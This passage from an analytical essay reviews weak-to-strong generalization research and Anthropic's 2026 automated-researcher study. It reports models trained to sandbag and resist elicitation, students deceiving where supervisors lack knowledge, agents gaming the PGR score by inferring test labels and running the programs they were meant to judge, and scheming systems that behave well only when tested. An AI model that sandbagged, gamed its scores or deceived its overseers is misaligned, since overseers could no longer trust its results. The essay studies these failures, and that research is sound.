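*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tests whether finetuning can recover abilities that were hidden artificially. The researchers trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew what the models could do. Finetuning on high-quality demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on every task except critiquing code. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password. People would lack high-quality demonstrations for tasks beyond their own ability.

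These models did not resist the finetuning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained other models to underperform selectively during reinforcement learning. Those models withstood the researchers' attempts to bring out the ability they had been trained to hide, while performing normally on related tasks. This shows that resistance is possible in principle, but not that a base model would develop it without such training.

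In Radhakrishnan's test for "scheming" models, his term for models that work against their overseers, a red team prepares copies of the strong model that try to undermine a method, and a blue team has to get good performance out of those copies anyway. He thinks the test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques. Some techniques examine a model's internal workings, so the red team would have to be free to alter those workings, which real scheming models probably could not do to the same extent. The test also assumes that researchers have learned little about how training shapes models, although weak-to-strong research largely aims to learn this.

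He concludes that it is unclear how anyone could become significantly confident that the techniques will work on scheming models, though he thinks "this isn't fatal". A more pessimistic commenter on his post expects that no weak-to-strong technique will ever look good on such a test, but that some scalable oversight techniques will.

Choosing more realistic tasks doesn't solve the problem either. Radhakrishnan suggests testing AI systems on work that people can check and that may be as hard as alignment research, such as designing secure cryptographic protocols. Developers could then test the same systems they planned to use. But he notes that a scheming system could probably tell these tasks from the ones that matter, and behave well only on the tests.

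This objection is serious for the solution claim, because if the training works only on honest models, developers need other evidence that their model is honest. It also limits what the testbed's results cover. A ranking of methods from experiments with honest students could still hold for honest superhuman models, but it is weak evidence about which method would work best on a scheming one. Researchers can extend the setup to students trained to withhold ability, as in the password experiment, although such students may not resemble models that learned to deceive on their own.

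### The experiments on weak-to-strong deception

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for a related failure in ordinary weak-to-strong training. In what they call "weak-to-strong deception", a strong model behaves well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly elsewhere.

The task was to judge which of two responses is less harmful. The supervisors were GPT-2 models, and the students were larger GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The supervisor's training, the student's training and the test each used 4,000 examples.

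The researchers then gave the student a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, they rewarded it whenever it made a harmful prediction. In another, they also trained it on 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since the most helpful answer is sometimes harmful.

The second goal made the student get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The deception score is the proportion of these lost answers that the strong model should have known and the weak model did not. Yang and colleagues trained both models on correct labels and counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%. If a student loses 100 correct answers, and only the strong model knew 30 of them, the score is 0.3.

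The scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. They rose as the gap between the two models widened. The same pattern appeared when the student learned only which response the supervisor preferred, without probabilities, and in further tests with Mistral and Llama models. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not help. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the scores, but much of the problem remained.

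A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its lost answers would fall in this region by chance. Yang and colleagues found that the deception score grew faster than the region did, and inferred that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

A less alarming explanation is that where a supervisor is unsure or wrong, its labels do little to reinforce the right answer, so a conflicting goal can change the student's answer more easily. This would produce high scores even if the student had learned nothing about the extent of its supervisor's knowledge. Yang and colleagues also compared students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones, without a second goal. They found the same pattern, but acknowledge that mistakes in the weak labels may account for it.

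Many of the students' new errors in the experiment were in places where the supervisor was poorly equipped to notice them. The researchers supplied the conflicting goal, so this doesn't show that the students had goals of their own, but it is a problem for a candidate solution whatever the cause. It also counts in favour of the testbed, because most students still outperformed their supervisors, so accuracy alone would have hidden the pattern.

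Later work has not settled how to interpret these errors. In 2025, Lang and colleagues cited weak-to-strong deception as a reason their method might not be reliable in future, since it depends on a strong model's prediction of whether it can answer a question. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how many of a strong model's errors were made confidently on examples where the weak model was uncertain. The variance of the strong model's scores was more strongly associated with such errors than the other quantities they studied, and they suggest using it as an early warning. But their measure doesn't require the strong model to know the right answer, so it also counts ordinary overconfidence as deception.

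*When Agents Collude* (2026) tests whether weak supervision can make a stronger model honest, whereas Burns and colleagues have to assume from the start that the model isn't deceptive. A weaker model that developers have aligned to be honest supervises a stronger one on that model's own output. The researchers then test whether the strong model avoids harmful actions and reports truthfully under pressure, both alone and in groups.

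### Training against a weakly supervised reward model

An honest model could still be unsafe to optimize against, which matters if developers turn the elicited knowledge into a reward model, as Burns and colleagues hope. PGR measures a reward model's accuracy on existing responses, but reinforcement learning produces new ones and favours those with high scores, including bad responses that the reward model overrates.

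Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest score to a particular kind of bad answer, which makes up one in 1,000 of a system's answers. This error would hardly show up in a test on typical answers. If developers take the highest-scoring of four answers, they will get one of these bad answers about 0.4% of the time, but if they choose from 1,000, they will get one about 63% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the system can learn to give that kind of answer every time.

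According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but answers improve by human standards only for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. To study it, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. Overoptimization persisted, though larger reward models and more data reduced it. Their setup reverses the weak-to-strong arrangement, because the larger model supplied the labels.

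The damage can be severe if the scoring is poor to begin with. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty automatic checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers before reinforcement learning, although only 30.5% were correct. After training, it accepted 99.4%, although only 2.2% were correct. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), some runs reached higher reward scores while their answers won fewer comparisons, but a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no sustained decline. Whether an inaccurate reward model leads to overoptimization therefore also depends on the model and the training algorithm.

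Burns and colleagues (2023) assume either that a little optimization will be enough to solve alignment or that researchers can make the elicited knowledge robust to more. They did not test this, but proposed as future work that once a weakly supervised reward model had a high performance gap recovered (PGR), researchers could run reinforcement learning against it. Leike likewise wrote that the team hadn't yet studied how robust such a reward model would be, although many of the ways he proposed to combine weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight depend on one.

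Later researchers have come closer to the necessary conditions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, naive finetuning gave PGRs between 32% and 146%, far above OpenAI's results on ChatGPT data, although the performance gaps were only about two to five points. With a pair of Qwen models, PGR was negative on three of the six datasets.

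They then tested each reward model on the other datasets of the same type. These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, naive finetuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
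| Strong model trained on correct labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The confidence loss leaves the student less accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3, but it clearly beats naive finetuning on the other two datasets. This reversal is a problem for the testbed as well as for the solution, because choosing a method by its PGR on familiar data would have selected the one that transferred worse. The reversal is unusually large, however. Across all the datasets and both model families, the two methods transferred about equally well.

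Weak supervision caused only a small part of the loss on new data. On average, a naively finetuned student was 6.37 points behind a strong model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Training the student on correct labels from the original dataset would still have left it 5.22 points behind, so weak labels added 1.15 points. Much of this fragility would therefore also affect reward models trained on good labels. Le and colleagues reduced the 1.15 points to 0.23 with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model.

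Testing a reward model on a new dataset is different from optimizing against it, however, because nobody chose the dataset's responses to exploit the model's mistakes. Le and colleagues did use their reward models to choose the best of four answers, and their method chose correctly 2.2 points more often than naive finetuning. Choosing among four answers is very light optimization, as the example above shows, and they left reinforcement learning for future work.

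In two of their four training procedures, Osooli and colleagues trained a reward model on weak labels and then optimized a strong model against it with reinforcement learning. They measured the strong model's confident errors on existing pairs of responses, but not whether its own responses got worse during training. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that was trained on easy problems and scored work on harder ones. Its human labels were supposed to be reliable, so it tested the effect of difficulty, not of a supervisor's mistakes.

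None of these studies answers the question that Burns and colleagues raised. Researchers could test it by adapting Gao and colleagues' design. A small model would label the preferences, a larger reward model would learn from those labels, and a gold reward model would score the system trained against the larger reward model. Researchers could then compare weak-to-strong methods by how much optimization each one withstands before the answers get worse. Without such a test, there is little evidence that a high PGR makes a reward model safe to optimize against, or that the methods with the highest PGR would still be the best after optimization.

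## Anthropic's 2026 use of the setup to test automated researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents search for training methods that would raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). This put heavy optimization pressure on PGR itself rather than on a reward model. The agents closed almost the whole gap on the dataset they worked with, but their methods did less well elsewhere, and some of their ways of raising the score had nothing to do with supervision.

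Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on OpenAI's 2023 paper. This time the main question was whether AI agents could do alignment research. Weak-to-strong training suited the test because a single number measures success.

### Nine agents and one score

The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could send a model's predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

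The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The teacher did better than chance but much worse than the student could. Each finetuning run took less than two hours. The researchers prepared three tasks: choosing the better of two chat responses, judging whether an answer to a math problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and one that differed from it, for example with harder programming problems.

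The agents developed their methods on the chat task, and the researchers kept the other two tasks for later tests. OpenAI's 2023 results had been weakest on chat preferences, so a high score on this task would address the most serious gap in them.

To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The first trains the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on those the teacher was confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, has the student produce its own labels. The fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best result was a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

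Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed human researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The two people tuned known methods, while nine agents could invent new ones and build on the human baselines. The result shows that agents can find high-scoring methods cheaply, but not how far two people would have got with the same freedom and 800 hours.

The researchers helped the agents by assigning each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow made them do worse because it kept them from running a small test before committing to a full experiment.

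### What the best methods did

One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on a check that needs no labels. The student sees each pair of chat responses in both orders and should prefer the same response each time. If it gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give B a 10% chance when B comes first. If it gives B 40%, the order is affecting its judgment. The method works as follows:

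1. It searches the strong model's internal representations for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. The search uses no labels, so the weak labels are needed only to decide which end of the direction means "better".
2. It compares the resulting answers with the weak labels and trains the student mostly on examples where the two agree.
3. It makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that make its answers more confident and more consistent between the two orders.
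4. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions after removing outliers.

The method uses the teacher's labels to orient the search and to guide one round of training, but not in the third step. The method's low reliance on the teacher doesn't reduce its PGR. Wen and colleagues say they deliberately allowed methods that don't depend on generalization from weak labels.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before training on them. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher labels B as better and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is then (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. The student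 trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then replace the strong model's original predictions in two further rounds of correction.

The simpler methods also did surprisingly well. One trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It reached 0.68. Training on confident labels alone was one of the human baselines, and none of those scored above 0.23. The second stage may explain the whole difference, but the agents could also tune their methods against the test score as often as they liked, so part of it may come from tuning or luck.

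### Held-out tasks and a production model

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It depends heavily on the strong model's answers before finetuning, which were much less accurate for code.

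They also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset about which chat responses are more helpful. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This was the label-correction method, and the example above shows how it can fail. If the strong model gives each response a 50% chance, Bayes' rule gives B a 60% chance, which is just the teacher's reliability, so the strong model has added nothing. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to bring those preferences out, since they only had the model choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first.

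Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. Its announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method", so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical report is the better guide because it specifically identifies the method as the one that scored 0.78. If the report is right, one good method did not transfer, and the method that scored 0.97 has not been tested on a production model.

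### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that the researchers had not intended:

- They exploited patterns in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In the coding data, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.
- They trained many copies with different random seeds and kept whichever scored best.
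- They used changes in the returned score to infer some of the correct test labels.
- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and so found out directly which ones worked.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

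Disqualifying them doesn't remove all the bias from the remaining scores. The agents used results on the test set to decide what to try next, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, it was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Luck can affect such choices considerably. If teacher and ceiling are ten points apart, a run that scores one point higher by chance gains 0.1 in PGR.

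Test sets meant to differ from the training data did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics and coding, these sets contained the same patterns as the training data, so methods that exploited those patterns still did well. The researchers therefore recommend trying the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### What the score can measure

The setup worked well for comparing methods quickly, and few alignment problems offer feedback this fast. The agents lost only a couple of hours on a bad idea, and nobody had to judge whether a result was good.

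But the feedback came from correct labels. The student never trained on them directly, but the agents used that feedback to search for a method over 800 hours. OpenAI's researchers had called early stopping with correct labels "cheating", and here the agents relied on such labels at every submission. People supervising a superhuman model on work they can't check could not build a server that returns PGR. They would have to find a method on tasks with known answers, then trust it on the rest. The results on mathematics, code and Sonnet 4 are therefore better evidence than the PGR of 0.97 about how this approach would work in future use.

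Those results give the testbed mixed support. The best method stayed ahead of the human baselines on all three tasks, as expected if rankings carry over, but the second method was ahead on two and behind on the third. All of these tests used models as supervisors, so they don't show whether the rankings would hold with human supervisors.

The trick of running the programs illustrates another limit. It would be a sensible way to check code outside the experiment, and it counts as cheating here only because the task represents work that nobody can check, a condition that PGR doesn't capture. A score of 0.97 can show that agents are good at raising PGR, which may be enough for a study of automated researchers. It doesn't necessarily show that weak labels are an adequate substitute for correct ones, which a study of supervision needs to establish.

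### The solution claim in 2026

Wen and colleagues treated the problem as more than a convenient exercise for agents. They write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would also make progress possible on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

Anthropic describes raising PGR as a "crisp" task, with a clear measure of success, and much of alignment research as "fuzzier". If the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train the agents themselves on fuzzier work, such as planning a research project, with people's imperfect judgments of the plans as the weak labels. Anthropic says it chose the problem because of this possibility, and that better methods might also help keep much smarter models aligned with human values.

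In 2026, Anthropic used the same experiment both to test automated researchers and to search for part of a solution to superalignment. The results don't yet support the second use. A method that recovers about half the gap when it moves from chat to code is still far from general, and planning research differs from chat more than judging code does.

Leike treats PGR similarly in *Alignment is not solved*, a post he wrote after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He lists weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers can measure progress, and where automated researchers could therefore be useful before they are good at fuzzy tasks. He says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite focusing much of its research on them. He still considers aligning models whose actions people no longer understand "an unsolved problem", and he still hopes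 to leave it to an automated researcher.

### Objections to automating the search

A reader commented on Leike's post that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may share errors and fail to notice them. The reader also doubted that anyone could separate out the fuzzy judgments and check each one, since even writing code involves many small decisions about what to plot or which result deserves attention.

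Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, people could end up confident in a dangerous model. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Many studies with the same hidden flaw can also look like independent evidence. Researchers in other fields often discover such errors later, but with a superhuman model the discovery might come after deployment.

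They cite the agents' work on PGR as an early stage of automation, in which people still choose the metric. Later, agents may propose their own metrics and even whole research programmes comparable to weak-to-strong generalization. A flaw in such a metric would affect all work that optimizes for it. The April study somewhat supports this worry, since the researchers failed to foresee the weaknesses of a metric and datasets that people had designed carefully.

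Bowkis and colleagues also raise a difficulty for Anthropic's plan to move from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Developers can train an agent on tasks they can grade and hope its ability carries over to tasks they can't, but they can't directly measure whether it has. They would need either a theory that predicts generalization or a better way to evaluate the work. A high PGR on gradable tasks therefore can't settle whether the plan works. Bowkis and colleagues still regard generalization and scalable oversight as the two leading approaches to the problem.

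Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, is more impressed, but he co-founded Anthropic, so he is not an independent judge. He calls the study a very early sign that AI research could be automated, and notes the failure on Sonnet 4. He describes proposing research directions as the "only meaningful role a human played", but people also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided which high scores to reject.

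### Later studies of automated research

Two later 2026 studies moved away from the weak-to-strong setup. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) presents two case studies of open-ended research. This kind of research involves decisions that agents can't make just by raising a score, such as which hypotheses to consider and what evidence would settle a question.

Anthropic's follow-up gave automated researchers a different task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic presents this as building on the weak-to-strong experiment, but the new study has no weak teacher and no PGR. It scores each method by the share of the gap it closes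 between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a model starts at 40% and reaches 70%, the method has closed 30 of 60 points, or half the gap.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure them. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors through, and so keep to tasks that don't depend on it. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. In April, weak-to-strong training had made scalable oversight look like a crisp task only by replacing it with a version that has known answers.

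The new design also guards against several problems of the earlier one. Agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and failing any of them reduced the total score to zero. Another benchmark was hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The April agents had worked with a single dataset, which may help explain why their methods transferred unevenly.

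Gaming became less of a problem but did not disappear. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported.

In one experiment, a slightly weaker model did help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to the plan of having an AI researcher align its successor than to weak-to-strong training. Sonnet 5 built the data from simple templates and public datasets, and it chose among more than 50 attempts using the same audit that produced the 65% score. Chen and colleagues did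 not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

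## Whether calling it a testbed was a clarification or a retreat

Researchers often narrow a claim after an experiment, and usually there is nothing wrong with that. It is a problem when they redefine success so that a failure no longer counts. Suppose a company announces a migraine drug, the drug does nothing in a trial, and the company then says the trial was meant to test a new way of measuring pain. To judge this explanation, we would want to know whether the trial plan already mentioned the new measure, whether the company admits that the drug failed, and whether the measure could itself prove useless.

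Similar questions apply to OpenAI's description of its weak-to-strong experiment as a testbed:

- Did the researchers use this description before they had bad results to explain?
- Did they withdraw any stronger claim, and did they do so openly?
- Did the description bring harder tests?
- Could the testbed still fail?

### Progressive and degenerating revisions

The last two questions draw on the philosophy of science. Karl Popper thought that honest researchers specify in advance when they would give up a position. Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued that no single experiment can refute a theory, and that we should judge a whole series of theories by how each one changes the last. He calls the series progressive if each new theory predicts unexpected facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. One way to degenerate is a "content-decreasing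 (linguistic) reinterpretation", which removes a conflict with the evidence only by changing what the words mean. Finding more evidence of the same kind isn't progress either. For example, someone who sees one white swan and proposes that all swans are white may go on to discover only more white swans.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably protect the "hard core" of a research programme by changing the assumptions around it. When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it before giving up the law of gravitation. This is good science as long as the programme keeps making successful new predictions, such as the return of Halley's comet. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose defenders explained the revolution in industrially backward Russia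 only after it had happened. The difference is a matter of degree, and a degenerating programme can recover.

The hard core of the 2023 paper is that a strong model already has the knowledge people want, so a weak supervisor only has to bring it out. The failure of the confidence loss on preference data did not refute this, since another method might succeed. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a task should be easier to elicit if the student represents it more clearly, and generative finetuning on the text of the conversations did raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). This is a small progressive step, provided the reasoning came before the result, which a published paper can't show. If they had replied only that preference data was never the point, the step would have been degenerating.

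Lakatos's test applies to theories, so it doesn't apply directly to an experimental setup, but it does apply to the claim that the setup's rankings of methods will carry over to human supervisors. Someone who replaces the claim to have a solution with this one is making a different prediction, not just a weaker one, because either claim could be true without the other. The confidence loss might work with human supervisors even if the setup had ranked other methods wrongly, and the setup might rank every method correctly even if none were good enough to use.

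### What the public knew, and when

When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it meant to solve superalignment, it did not mention training strong models on weak labels. The public first heard of the experiment in December, from Burns's preview talk and then from the paper. Both times, Burns and his colleagues described it as an analogy and admitted that reward modeling had gone badly. So the public never knew of the experiment as a solution without also knowing its main failure.

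"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" was written after the researchers had seen their results, so its wording can't fully settle whether they intended a testbed from the start. They might have hoped for a solution and called it a testbed only after the reward models gave disappointing results. The design of the experiment is some evidence against this. They had to put a small model in the human's place before they could get any results, so the analogy between the small model and a human supervisor came before the disappointment.

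### What OpenAI took back

OpenAI withdrew very little. Burns and colleagues softened some sentences for the conference version without explaining why, but they kept the claim that weak-to-strong techniques could be a "key ingredient" in aligning superintelligence.

The clearest withdrawal was of prize money. In his talk, Burns promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year, as well as $7 million in grants. According to a note on the transcript, the prize money has gone into the grants programme instead. The prizes might have encouraged follow-up work, but cancelling them did not change any claim about the research.

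Burns and colleagues did not withdraw their stronger claim, which counts against calling the testbed description a retreat. Calling it a clarification is also awkward, because they never said how much progress would turn a promising method into a solution.

### The follow-up tests proposed in 2023

The testbed description did bring harder tests, at least on paper. In Section 6.2, Burns and colleagues proposed a series of follow-up tests and questions, and some of the answers could have shown that their setup was misleading. These are the proposals about the setup and about scientific understanding, with the most relevant later work:

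| Proposal | Later work | State |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the differences in imitation and pretraining leakage | Yao compares models at different stages of pretraining | Neither fixed |
| Check the results with human supervisors, such as third-grade children | Ye and colleagues use adults who are short of time | Partly done |
| Extend the methods to complicated generative tasks | Ye and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Done for several tasks |
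| Optimize against a weakly supervised reward model | Le and colleagues choose the best of four answers; Osooli and colleagues use reinforcement learning but don't track the quality of new answers | Mostly open |
| Test whether prompting results predict the future less well than finetuning results | None known | Open |
| Find further differences from the future problem | Jeon and colleagues give the supervisor unfamiliar data; Yang and colleagues give the student a conflicting goal | Partly done |
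| Explain why reward models did worse than language tasks | Le and colleagues get higher PGRs on public preference data, but only with one model family | Unexplained |
| Find out what makes a concept easy to elicit | Yao finds that long pretraining matters | Partly done |
| Estimate errors without correct labels | Charikar and colleagues relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor | Works only if the student is known to be better |
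| Extrapolate errors with scaling laws | Theoretical work that Yao cites | No known test across a gap as wide as OpenAI's |
| Measure how different label errors affect the student | *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares the mistakes of the two models | Partly done |

Researchers outside OpenAI's team did all of this later work. Much of the other follow-up research develops new methods and theory. In a review of the field, Somerstep and colleagues describe methods that compare a weak model before and after RLHF and transfer the difference to a strong model. Yao's bibliography includes methods that use debate, ensembles and mixtures of experts, as well as an extension to vision models. Some of these may prove useful, but showing that a student beats its supervisor on another dataset often just adds one more confirming example. The proposals that could discredit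 the testbed have received less attention.

The test with human supervisors is a good example. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes a method that asks the weak supervisor for several answers and gives more weight to the labels that seem reliable. The method works less well if the supervisor is consistently wrong. The paper says this should matter less with people, whose labels are unlikely to be entirely meaningless, but it leaves adapting the method to human labels for further research.

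A commenter on an alignment forum expected human labels to be much worse, because people asked to choose between two actions they can't understand would choose almost at random. The commenter thought developers would notice this and stop using such labels. They might instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks people can judge, then tell it what they want. If so, the setup imitates a situation that developers would avoid. Experiments with people who can't do the task at all could show which expectation is closer, but the workers in Ye and colleagues' study could have done the task with more time.

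Burns and colleagues conjectured that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, and they hoped to test this themselves. Others have since built methods on prompting without checking it. *CritICL* (2026), for example, describes a method that collects critiques of a small model's mistakes and shows a stronger model the ones that match the kind of mistake a new question is likely to cause. Generic critiques and critiques matched to the wrong kind of mistake both helped less, so the matching contributes something. But the experiment doesn't show whether the method would still work on knowledge that the strong model had never seen in text.

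The paper also lists properties that researchers could look for without correct answers, such as consistency, and later methods have used them. Lang and colleagues added another property, the strong model's own estimate of whether it knows an answer. They trained this estimate only on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and found that it carried over to some degree to five other datasets, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. This is encouraging because people would have to use the method on unfamiliar tasks, although they could check the answers in all six datasets.

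Much of the new theory on the scientific questions explains results from 2023. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains why generative finetuning, which is extra training on task-related text, helps. In its mathematical model, this training makes the strong model concentrate on the target task, which reduces one of the terms that limit how accurately it can learn that task. By Lakatos's standard, such an explanation counts as progress only if it also explains something new.

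*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also describes the strong student's advantage over its supervisor differently, as learning the target task while keeping knowledge of other tasks that the supervisor never had. PGR measures only performance on the target task, so it would not capture this advantage. A theorem of this kind may be valuable, but it doesn't show that a student makes fewer mistakes than its teacher on the task they share.

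*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) points to a difference that was not on the original list. It warns that a misaligned weak model can pass its misalignment on to the strong one, whereas the supervisor in OpenAI's experiments lacked knowledge but was not misaligned. The researchers could not investigate how someone might exploit this transfer because they had no suitable set of malicious human labels. The warning matters most for plans in which weaker AIs supervise stronger ones.

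The gaps in this record don't show that anyone dropped a test to protect the testbed. Nobody seems to have announced abandoning one, the team that made the proposals broke up five months after publishing them, and some tests are expensive. But three years after the paper, there is still little direct evidence on whether results from the setup carry over to human supervisors.

### Whether the testbed could still fail

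A testbed doesn't have to match the future problem exactly, but it is useful only if its results carry over to that problem. Calling the experiment a testbed therefore doesn't excuse every difference between the two. Suppose that method A recovers 80% of the gap in today's experiments and method B recovers 50%, but A, unlike B, depends on the student being poor at imitating its supervisor. With a superhuman student that imitates people well, A might fall to 5% while B falls only to 45%. Researchers who had chosen A based on the testbed results would then have the worse method.

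Calling the setup a testbed partly protects its results against differences that affect every method equally. If better imitation halved both methods' scores, method A would still lead method B by 40% to 25%. Researchers would have been right to choose A based on the testbed, even if recovering 40% of the gap was not enough to make a superhuman model safe.

The two differences that worried Burns and colleagues most, easy imitation and leakage, are unlikely to affect every method equally. In their experiment, easy imitation removed nearly all of the confidence loss's benefit. They also expected leakage to favour prompting, which had at least matched naive finetuning for the largest students. They published a ranking of methods and warned in the same paper that it might not last, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they called their setup a testbed to avoid the problem.

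A broader doubt is whether results from small models extrapolate. An appendix on the blog Cold Takes, which does not discuss OpenAI's experiment, compares the difficulty to that of learning about some dangers from experiments on mice. The writer has more hope for experiments on small AI models, but is "fairly unmoved" by those that researchers had offered as evidence about the risk of AI takeover. Someone with this doubt has no more reason to trust weak-to-strong generalization as a testbed than as a solution.

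The testbed can fail, but Burns and colleagues made it hard to say when it has. They said that a good setup should give "qualitatively similar" results but never defined the phrase. If a method had a PGR of 70% with a small model as supervisor and 30% with third-grade children, one reader could call the results similar because both are positive, and another could say that the method had lost more than half of its effect. Their weaker check, that the findings should prove useful with current models, has no deadline, so nobody can say that the research has failed it.

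"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision as a near-term milestone. It is less specific about failure. Missing the milestone need not count as failure, and the paper names no performance gap recovered (PGR) below which the approach would be abandoned.

They could have set such a limit, for example by promising to stop treating weak-to-strong training as a candidate solution if no method reached a PGR of 50% on preference data within three years. They would have had to specify the models, the data and the use of correct answers. Otherwise later results, such as those of Le and colleagues and of Anthropic's agents, would support both keeping and dropping it as a candidate.

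By Popper's standard, the missing limit is a serious fault. Lakatos would be more lenient, because he would look at what the programme has discovered since. Some of its findings are more than confirming examples. Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain roughly equals its disagreement with the teacher, and Yao found that the effect appears rather abruptly during pretraining. Ye and colleagues' ranking of two methods held when human workers replaced small models, which is a successful prediction of the testbed claim itself, but just one. The solution claim has no comparable success, because the best methods of 2026 did much worse when moved from chat to code.

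### The case for a retreat

No critic seems to have accused OpenAI in print of retreating from calling weak-to-strong generalization a solution to calling it a testbed, so the case for a retreat has to be reconstructed. The closest published complaint is the opposite, that people had begun to treat OpenAI's analogy as a method.

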